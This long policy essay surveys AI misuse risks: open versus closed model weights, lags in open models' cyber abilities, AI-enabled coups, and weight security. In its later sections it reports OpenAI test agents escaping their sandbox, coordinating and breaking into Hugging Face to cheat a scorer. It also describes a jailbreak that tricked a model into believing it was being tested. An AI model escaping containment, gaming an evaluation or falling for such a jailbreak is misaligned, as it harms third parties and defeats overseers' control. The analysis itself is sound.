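The developers' longer documents are more balanced than the phrase "in the wrong hands", but many more people will have seen the World Cup advertisement than have read a 20,000-word essay. Anthropic also used the phrase when it explained a donation to support AI policies it favours, writing that "in the wrong hands" models like Mythos Preview could threaten hospitals and the energy grid.

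### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics say the companies benefit from these warnings in two ways. A model dangerous enough to threaten the power grid must be very capable, so the warning also advertises the model. And if the public is frightened, governments may pass rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The second effect is called regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's interest.

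Sam Altman made the first charge in his "fear-based marketing" remark about Mythos, though OpenAI has since issued similar warnings about Astra. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's planned public share sale.

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, is the best-known source of the second charge. According to Market Briefs' *Anthropic CEO Fires Back After Trump Officials Call Company "Fear-Mongers"* (2025), he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that was damaging start-ups. The dispute began with Clark's remarks about AI being unpredictable, but Sacks had already applied the criticism to warnings about misuse. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly supports him,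 reports that in May 2025 he cited Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as an example of sensationalism. He didn't deny that AI posed real risks, but thought the company was exaggerating them without evidence.

The investor Gavin Baker, by contrast, blamed Amodei's warnings in August 2026 for helping to turn Americans against AI and data centres, and asked him to advocate more positively for his industry, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). If Baker is right, the warnings are bad for business, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are clever marketing.

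Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that engineers, investors and corporate buyers take AI developers' warnings as a sign of diligence, while ordinary people learn to associate AI with danger. She notes that airlines stopped advertising their safety long ago for this reason. Anthropic's World Cup film included a burning house and rows of tombstones, and Altman said he had thought it was satire.

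Amodei replied to Baker on 15 August. He said he had talked about AI's benefits roughly as much as its risks, and blamed the public's hostility on a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Dario Amodei pointed out that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or spending on training, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). He added that many people see regulation as a way to restrain big companies rather than to help them. Sacks was not persuaded and replied that rich industries often get governments to write the rules they want.

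OpenAI also denies seeking publicity. It said it announced in August that Astra might have critical abilities in order to be transparent with the public and security researchers (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Some outsiders defend the companies. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that researchers without ties to those companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but weaker evidence about misuse, because the survey question covered any disaster caused by AI. Sincere people can also overstate a danger, particularly when they profit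 from doing so.

Some of the companies' precautions have also slowed their work or raised their costs. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Amodei writes that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some Claude models. A company that cared only about publicity could have issued the warning without taking these precautions.

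The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss. Amodei fears that companies will drop their classifiers to save money unless a law requires them, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. This is a sound argument for a law, but the developer of an open-weight model could not fully comply, because it does not control the computers on which other people run the model. Exempting small companies would not help an open-weight developer large enough to reach the frontier. Such a law could therefore protect the public and also hurt Anthropic's competitors, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting it.

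## The case for releasing models openly

Many technology companies believe that wide access to AI makes the world safer. They think malicious actors will get capable models anyway, so the people defending against them should have such models too.

The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It appeared days after reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signers on the first day, including Nvidia and Microsoft. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 a few days later, and Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight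 AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

Many of the signers stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them, Hugging Face distributes them, and DoorDash uses them. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed, but they gave up little by signing, because the letter asks governments not to ban open weights and doesn't commit signers to publishing their own.

### What open models offer defenders

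The signers argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI agree, which is why they give vetted defenders access to their most dangerous models. The signers and the two companies disagree about who else should have access. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to 40 companies, whereas a small hospital, a town council or a volunteer who maintains free software can download an open-weight model without asking anyone.

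In July, Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's escaped models. Its staff were trying to reverse engineer the software the attackers had used, taking it apart to see how it worked. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked this work, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports.

This is a strong example because the defender was under attack and had no time to apply for special access. But better classifiers or an emergency process for vetting defenders might also have solved the problem. Hugging Face also knows far more about running open models than most cyberattack victims do.

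Open models also seem good enough for much defensive work. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on investigating attacks and finding flaws. It performed about as well as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, though the firm suspected Z.ai of illegally distilling the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

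Wide access could also make theft less dangerous. A gang that steals a restricted model has a tool that most of its victims lack. If the model is already public, the victims can use it too, to look for weaknesses in their own systems that the gang might exploit. This only helps if the model is about as useful for defence as for attack.

### Outside scrutiny and concentrated power

The signers compare open models to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which anyone can check for flaws. They point out that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that some safety research requires access to the weights, and it does such research itself.

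But people can read software code, whereas nobody can simply read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Maintainers of open-source software can also fix a flaw by publishing an update that most users want to install, but a malicious user of an open-weight model will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace.

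A test by the security firm Mindgard shows both the value and the limits of outside scrutiny. Its researchers took a week to get around the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, partly by convincing it that it was in a secure test environment. CBS News reports that the model then produced instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin, though instructions that sound confident may not work. Mindgard told Moonshot but said it had received no reply. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the developers of those models can change the safeguards for every customer at once and look for others who have tried the same trick.

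The signers also argue that releasing models openly spreads power more widely. If a few companies control the best AI, everyone else depends on them, and each company becomes a single point of failure. With an open-weight model, a customer can keep its data private and continue using the model even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. This argument appeals to people who fear that a company's leaders or a government might misuse AI. However, open weights still leave power unevenly distributed, because an organisation with a large data centre can run far more copies of a model than a university can.

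### Amodei's reply

Amodei responded on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control.

Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because malicious actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret without publishing the weights.

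He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. He again uses biology as his example, writing that defending a population against a weaponised virus would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

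The letter's argument about defenders deals only with cybersecurity, so both sides could be right. Wide access might help a company protect its software without helping a country stop an epidemic.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and concedes that the tests would work only if China took part. He also wants to keep powerful chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation.

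He doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If failing had no consequences, the tests would do little to protect anyone. If it prevented publication, the rule would in effect ban some of the most capable open models. Developers of open models would also find the tests harder to pass without classifiers or account bans.

### How far behind open models are

Keeping a model closed delays malicious actors only until another developer openly releases a comparable one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates this delay by comparing the best open models with closed models that reached similar scores earlier. The scores come from an index that combines results on many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 analysis.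 The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag of any single model is much less certain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

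Others have found longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on tests with private questions. That would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as their developers do.

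AISI measured the lag on hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require a decade of security experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

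AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded from these results that the best open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this task was therefore probably longer than seven months.

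AISI warns that these results apply only to hacking and can't be used to judge how far open models lag in other areas, such as biology. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) offers a possible explanation for the longer lag on the network, suggesting that open models can look strong on the surface but are sometimes worse at generalising. Anthropic sells closed models, but his explanation is consistent with AISI's results. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

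The most recent estimate of open models' lag is slightly longer. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Did abilities from April spread by November?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, they should have gained its new abilities between August and November. Some of those abilities did spread in roughly that time, but open models had apparently not matched all of them.

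Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a cyber test, in one of ten attempts. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

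An attacker who can keep trying may not mind a low success rate. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts would be 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. A model that succeeded six times in ten would have a slightly higher chance after only three attempts. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while the first failed attempt against a real company might alert its staff. One success in ten attempts is also too little evidence to estimate the success rate precisely.

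Kimi K3 was much worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The security firm Irregular was more impressed by Kimi K3's performance on long hacking tasks. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that the model could solve some tasks that no publicly tested model had solved at the end of 2025 and closed models first solved in early 2026.

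Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own figures, which put the model level with Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 against 78.0). Epoch's independent estimate is less favourable. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading models, which means it matches those of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

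In November the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a restricted OpenAI model on two simulated company networks. The DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, with the DeepSeek model achieving 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's 27.

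Closed models have kept improving too. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected simulated network. By the time open models can do what closed models could do in April, the most dangerous abilities may be newer ones.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

The delay is best used to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received Mythos Preview in April. They disclosed about 36 more flaws per company per month than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies would predict, on a base of 29. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32.

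The increase in disclosed flaws is about 120%, but it falls to about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large companies from outside China. The smaller figure is probably closer to the model's real effect, because those companies are more like the 13 that received the model. But Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been unusually well prepared to use it.

Once a flaw is found, fixing it can help attackers. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's source code before users receive the update, and someone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but these attacks mean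 that a head start is of little use to people whose software updates arrive late.

The number of flaws can also overwhelm defenders. In October 2026, so many serious ones became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought that the people and money going into patching the internet had only increased, and saw reports of strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosed flaws does not prove that harm has risen, since defenders find and disclose many flaws in order to fix them.

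Developers of open models can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its notes on *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to update the old equipment in a hospital or power station.

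Even some supporters of open models are uneasy about publishing the strongest ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI joined the letter, the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking abilities at or near the frontier.

### The cost of running a large model

Even when a model's weights are free, running it takes expensive computers. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times the 32 gigabytes on a top gaming graphics card. Compressing the weights might halve that, but 1.4 terabytes is still far too much for a home computer.

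Most people would therefore rent, and the prices are low. AISI estimated that a long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested. Vals' attempts cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, said such prices give defenders a strong reason to use open models. The low prices are also a strong reason for criminals to use them.

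But a criminal who rents has to deal with a company again. A hosting company that runs the model could screen requests and close accounts, though open-weight models don't force it to. Someone who rents bare computers and installs the model themselves has more privacy but pays more and needs more skill. Cost and the risk of being noticed therefore hinder a lone attacker more than an organised gang, and hardly hinder a state.

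That obstacle is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, and applies to hacking, then by about April 2027 someone with a good home computer could run a model that hacks as well as the best models of April 2026, without needing a hosting company.

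## Views that place the danger elsewhere

Supporters of closed and open models disagree about who should have powerful AI, but both treat access as the main issue. Other people accept that misuse happens but think the main danger lies elsewhere. Some of them say an attacker who gets hold of a powerful model still lacks most of what an attack requires. Others are more afraid of the people who already control the technology, or of the AI itself.

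### What an attacker needs besides AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see AI as a general-purpose technology that will change society gradually, as earlier ones did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that developers can't build a model that nobody can misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have.

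Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password. The criminal searches social media for personal details, picks a target, writes a persuasive email and uses the stolen password. If a model receives only the request for a persuasive email, nothing shows whether the customer is a fraudster or a marketing department, so refusing would fail honest customers and agreeing would help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals hinder casual attackers, but they want the main defences to be where the attack reaches its victim, such as email filters and browser warnings, which work whether a person or an AI model wrote the message.

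For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the purchase of materials. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that an attacker also needs specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which people acquire mostly by practice. An attacker must also pay for all this without getting caught, and buying dangerous materials can attract police attention whether a person or an AI chose them.

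Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. Governments can guard uranium, though doing so has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the basic techniques are public and adversaries can catch up within months.

Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, reaches similar recommendations without claiming that AI adds little. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July 2026, he writes that models already help attackers and that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in hacking. He wants defences against chemical and biological weapons to be largely physical because well-funded attackers can always use open-weight models, whatever the developers of closed ones do.

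In his account, how much AI adds to the danger of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons depends on how far a lack of knowledge stops people from making them, and on how much of that knowledge a model can supply. Two physicists once designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone, so the main obstacle to building one is getting the nuclear material. Many ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are easier to get, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so AI might help more with these weapons.

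How much AI adds to the danger depends on which step it helps with, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of making the weapon and a 20% chance of avoiding arrest. If these chances are independent, the group succeeds one time in 1,000. A model that made a workable plan certain would raise this to two in 1,000. If the model also coached the group through the laboratory work and raised that chance to 50%, the group would succeed ten times in 1,000. Better screening that cut the chance of getting materials from 10% to 1% would bring this back to one in 1,000, without any restriction on AI.

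That calculation assumes the screening exists, but the study of DNA suppliers that Amodei cites suggests it often doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected such defences, and blame a slow American policymaking system in which too many people can block a decision. They make a strong case for building these defences, but that doesn't mean we can rely on them before they are built.

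The argument is also much weaker for hacking, which needs no dangerous materials and little money. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They take some comfort from the history of automated tools that find software flaws. These tools have worked on a superhuman scale for years, anyone can download them, and they are now used mainly for defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

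The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its risks. In their summary, he objects that new AI abilities surprise even the developers, which could justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. It is hard to prepare a hospital or a DNA supplier for an ability that nobody has foreseen. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies, though it says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

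Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extraordinary measures tend to grow. If open models are only months behind, a government that wants to stop dangerous abilities from spreading will have to license releases, then restrict open weights, and perhaps control what researchers publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, but later dropped most of those restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

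Yet they concede that restricting access may help in the short run and that a few months' delay could give defenders time to prepare. On that point they are close to the developers who hold models back, and they differ from them mainly over what to do when the delay ends.

### People who already control the technology

A company's leaders already have access to its AI, and a government may be able to demand it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

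People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to her, so that they pass every safety test and act on her behalf once an army has installed them. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

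Rescorla describes a simpler version of secret loyalties, in which a developer could train a programming model to write insecure code only for particular customers. This would be hard to detect, partly because models make mistakes anyway and a deliberate flaw looks much like an accidental one.

A less senior insider could also do harm. Researchers often test versions of a model that have no trained refusals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could use such a model to organise a massive cyberattack, or get an AI system to hand its weights to a foreign government.

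The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 showed how a government might put pressure on a developer. Anthropic had supported the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. DW quotes Amodei as calling such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He also said that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control.

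The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But he gave Anthropic until Friday afternoon to agree, or the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Officials also threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force the company to comply.

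Anthropic still refused and said it would fight the designation in court. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not support the company's warnings about AI, later listed the designation among worrying examples of government control.

The two sides disagreed about what a legitimate customer could do with a model and who should decide; neither was trying to steal anything. A rule that allows any lawful use offers limited protection if the danger is a government that can change the law or interpret it in its own favor. But a company that can overrule an elected government on military matters has power that voters never gave it. The dispute shows that a developer's own rules may be one of the few obstacles to a use of AI that many citizens would fear, though it is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup.

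Measures against theft can increase the danger from insiders. One way to protect a model's weights is to limit who can access them and who knows what the model can do. But the employees who lose access might have noticed their chief executive using the model to gain power, or refused to help. Rivals, courts and legislators can't guard against an ability they have never heard of, and outside experts can't check a secret model for secret loyalties.

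Companies already know things about their unreleased models that the public doesn't. Transformer reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models posted its test results on GitHub despite an instruction to keep them private. The company apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose this. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but they can file these reports privately and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

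A company can keep its model weights secure and still let auditors see what its models can do and how its leaders use them. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, along with clear rules against misuse by insiders. They also want developers to share their best systems with several institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

However, AI can be shared too widely. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that rival companies' models, and eventually open models, will match Mythos's hacking abilities. A much smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment, which might help it take power. Giving a model to a parliament, a court and an independent auditor makes it harder for one leader to dominate the others. Publishing the model's weights does this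 too, but it also makes the model available to anyone who wants to overthrow all of them.

Fear of a coup could itself encourage a struggle for control. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* imagines leaders responding to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, but offers this only as something to think about.

The main weakness of the coup scenarios is that they assume AI far more capable than today's. No current model can replace an army or a civil service, whereas criminals are using AI now. But it makes sense to set the rules early, because a leader who already had such AI could block them.

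### The AI itself, and the attack on Hugging Face

Some people worry more about whether anyone controls an AI system than about who controls it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is their best evidence so far.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. To solve one, an AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) must find a flaw in software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it used versions less inclined to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the classifiers that protect its public service, according to its first disclosure (July 2026).

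The agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared file system, and then a way onto the internet. Most of the problems they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had solved, and some may have been impossible. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details left exposed online. Over the next three days the agents broke into the company's systems.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they found about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents already knew how to get the hidden codes by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the codes. The effort was wasted because the scorer OpenAI was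 using didn't make the check they were trying to evade.

OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and mentions no theft of model weights.

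OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" because the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and stopped. Another had doubts but carried on after a fellow agent wrote "GO", which it treated as permission. Transformer warns of an even worse outcome, in which a model copies its own weights to outside computers. Malicious people might then find the weights without anyone having stolen them.

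The attack does not show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). It also does not show that the public version of ChatGPT would behave this way. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself when it badly needed good news, but models are plausibly more reckless when a company has removed their safeguards and told them to hack.

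The case is relevant to the fear of malicious people, even though none took part. If agents can break into a technology company without anyone directing them, someone could presumably direct similar agents to do it on purpose. OpenAI expects this, and says that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities. However, some of its agents had far more computing power for reasoning than any customer can buy, so the attack provides little evidence of what a fraudster with an ordinary account could do. It also provides no evidence of how many people would want to try.

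Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative of the AI risks they discussed, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. They expected people to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They argued that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its developer would shut it down and redesign it. In their view, models that deceive their testers are an engineering problem, and AI can help detect the deception.

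OpenAI's response fits this account fairly well. It deactivated the internal model that had led the attack, delayed other training and added controls. It also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, although it improved that monitoring with hindsight. But the harm to Hugging Face happened during a test, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch bad behaviour safely.

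Sceptics can fairly call OpenAI careless, since it set the agents a hacking task, weakened their safeguards and failed to watch them. OpenAI itself concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Both explanations seem partly right. Better monitoring would probably have stopped the agents, but their task never included attacking another company. They were still only trying to pass a test, which is far from trying to take over the world.

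### Which views fit together, and what they imply for policy

Someone can easily hold both the fear of a coup and the fear of AI itself, because both are largely about what happens inside AI companies before the public sees a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, which they consider a bigger problem than AI accidents. This is consistent with their doubts about how much AI helps attackers, since a lone attacker lacks the materials, money and staff that a government already has. The view that AI is a normal technology is harder to reconcile with the belief that it will soon replace armies or escape human control.

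Rescorla combines parts of all three views. He wants physical defences against weapons, warns that customers have to trust whoever supplies their AI, and advises anyone building an AI agent to plan as if the model were malicious. All of this is compatible with a fear of outsiders, since a thief could work for a government that wants to stay in power.

People who hold any of these views can support screening DNA orders and repairing the software of hospitals and power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defences would help against misaligned AI. These defences would do little against a coup by the government that runs them.

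Restricting the release of powerful models is more divisive. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for new models and restrictions on open weights. People who fear a coup have reason to oppose any rule that leaves the best AI with one company or one ministry. Those who fear the AI itself are more likely to favour restrictions, since nobody can recall a misaligned model once its weights are public. But a rule about releases wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it. People with this fear have more reason to want slower development. OpenAI now says it will pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI development could leave defenders without the tools they need.

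Almost everyone can accept better security for model weights, but they would expect different things from it. If AI is a normal technology, security gains a few months at most. If the AI itself is the danger, security is worth much more, because it may also stop a model from copying itself to other computers. People who fear a coup would also want outside oversight, so that the security doesn't hide what the company's leaders are doing.

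Outside checks on AI companies have the broadest appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that both they and their opponents want transparency and auditing. So far American law requires little of either. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire auditors to check whether they follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, noted that OpenAI seemingly wouldn't have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

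## How model weights could be stolen, and what it takes to prevent it

People who disagree about what makes AI dangerous can agree that developers should guard their model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024, remains the usual guide to what that would take. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes a level of security to match each class. Companies and policymakers still use these levels as a shared measure of security, although RAND did not intend them as a formal standard and did not grade any company.

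The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, and most of the others were security specialists from government and industry. The researchers included a method of stealing weights if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public, which outsiders can't check. One of the six researchers also runs the security firm Irregular, which has an interest in companies taking the threat seriously. But attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 methods somewhere, and many of the cases are well documented.

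### Nine groups of attack

The 38 routes fall into nine groups. Nearly all the examples below come from outside the AI industry, because spies and criminals have been targeting banks, shops and governments for much longer.

| Group | Routes | A past example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The WannaCry attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | In 2022 a hacker got into Uber by deceiving staff. |
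| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which made cipher machines, and weakened its products. |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A thief stole a laptop on which a US government employee kept copies of 17.5 million people's records. |
| Attacks specific to AI, including distillation | 5 | Researchers worked out part of some OpenAI models' weights by using the models as customers do. |
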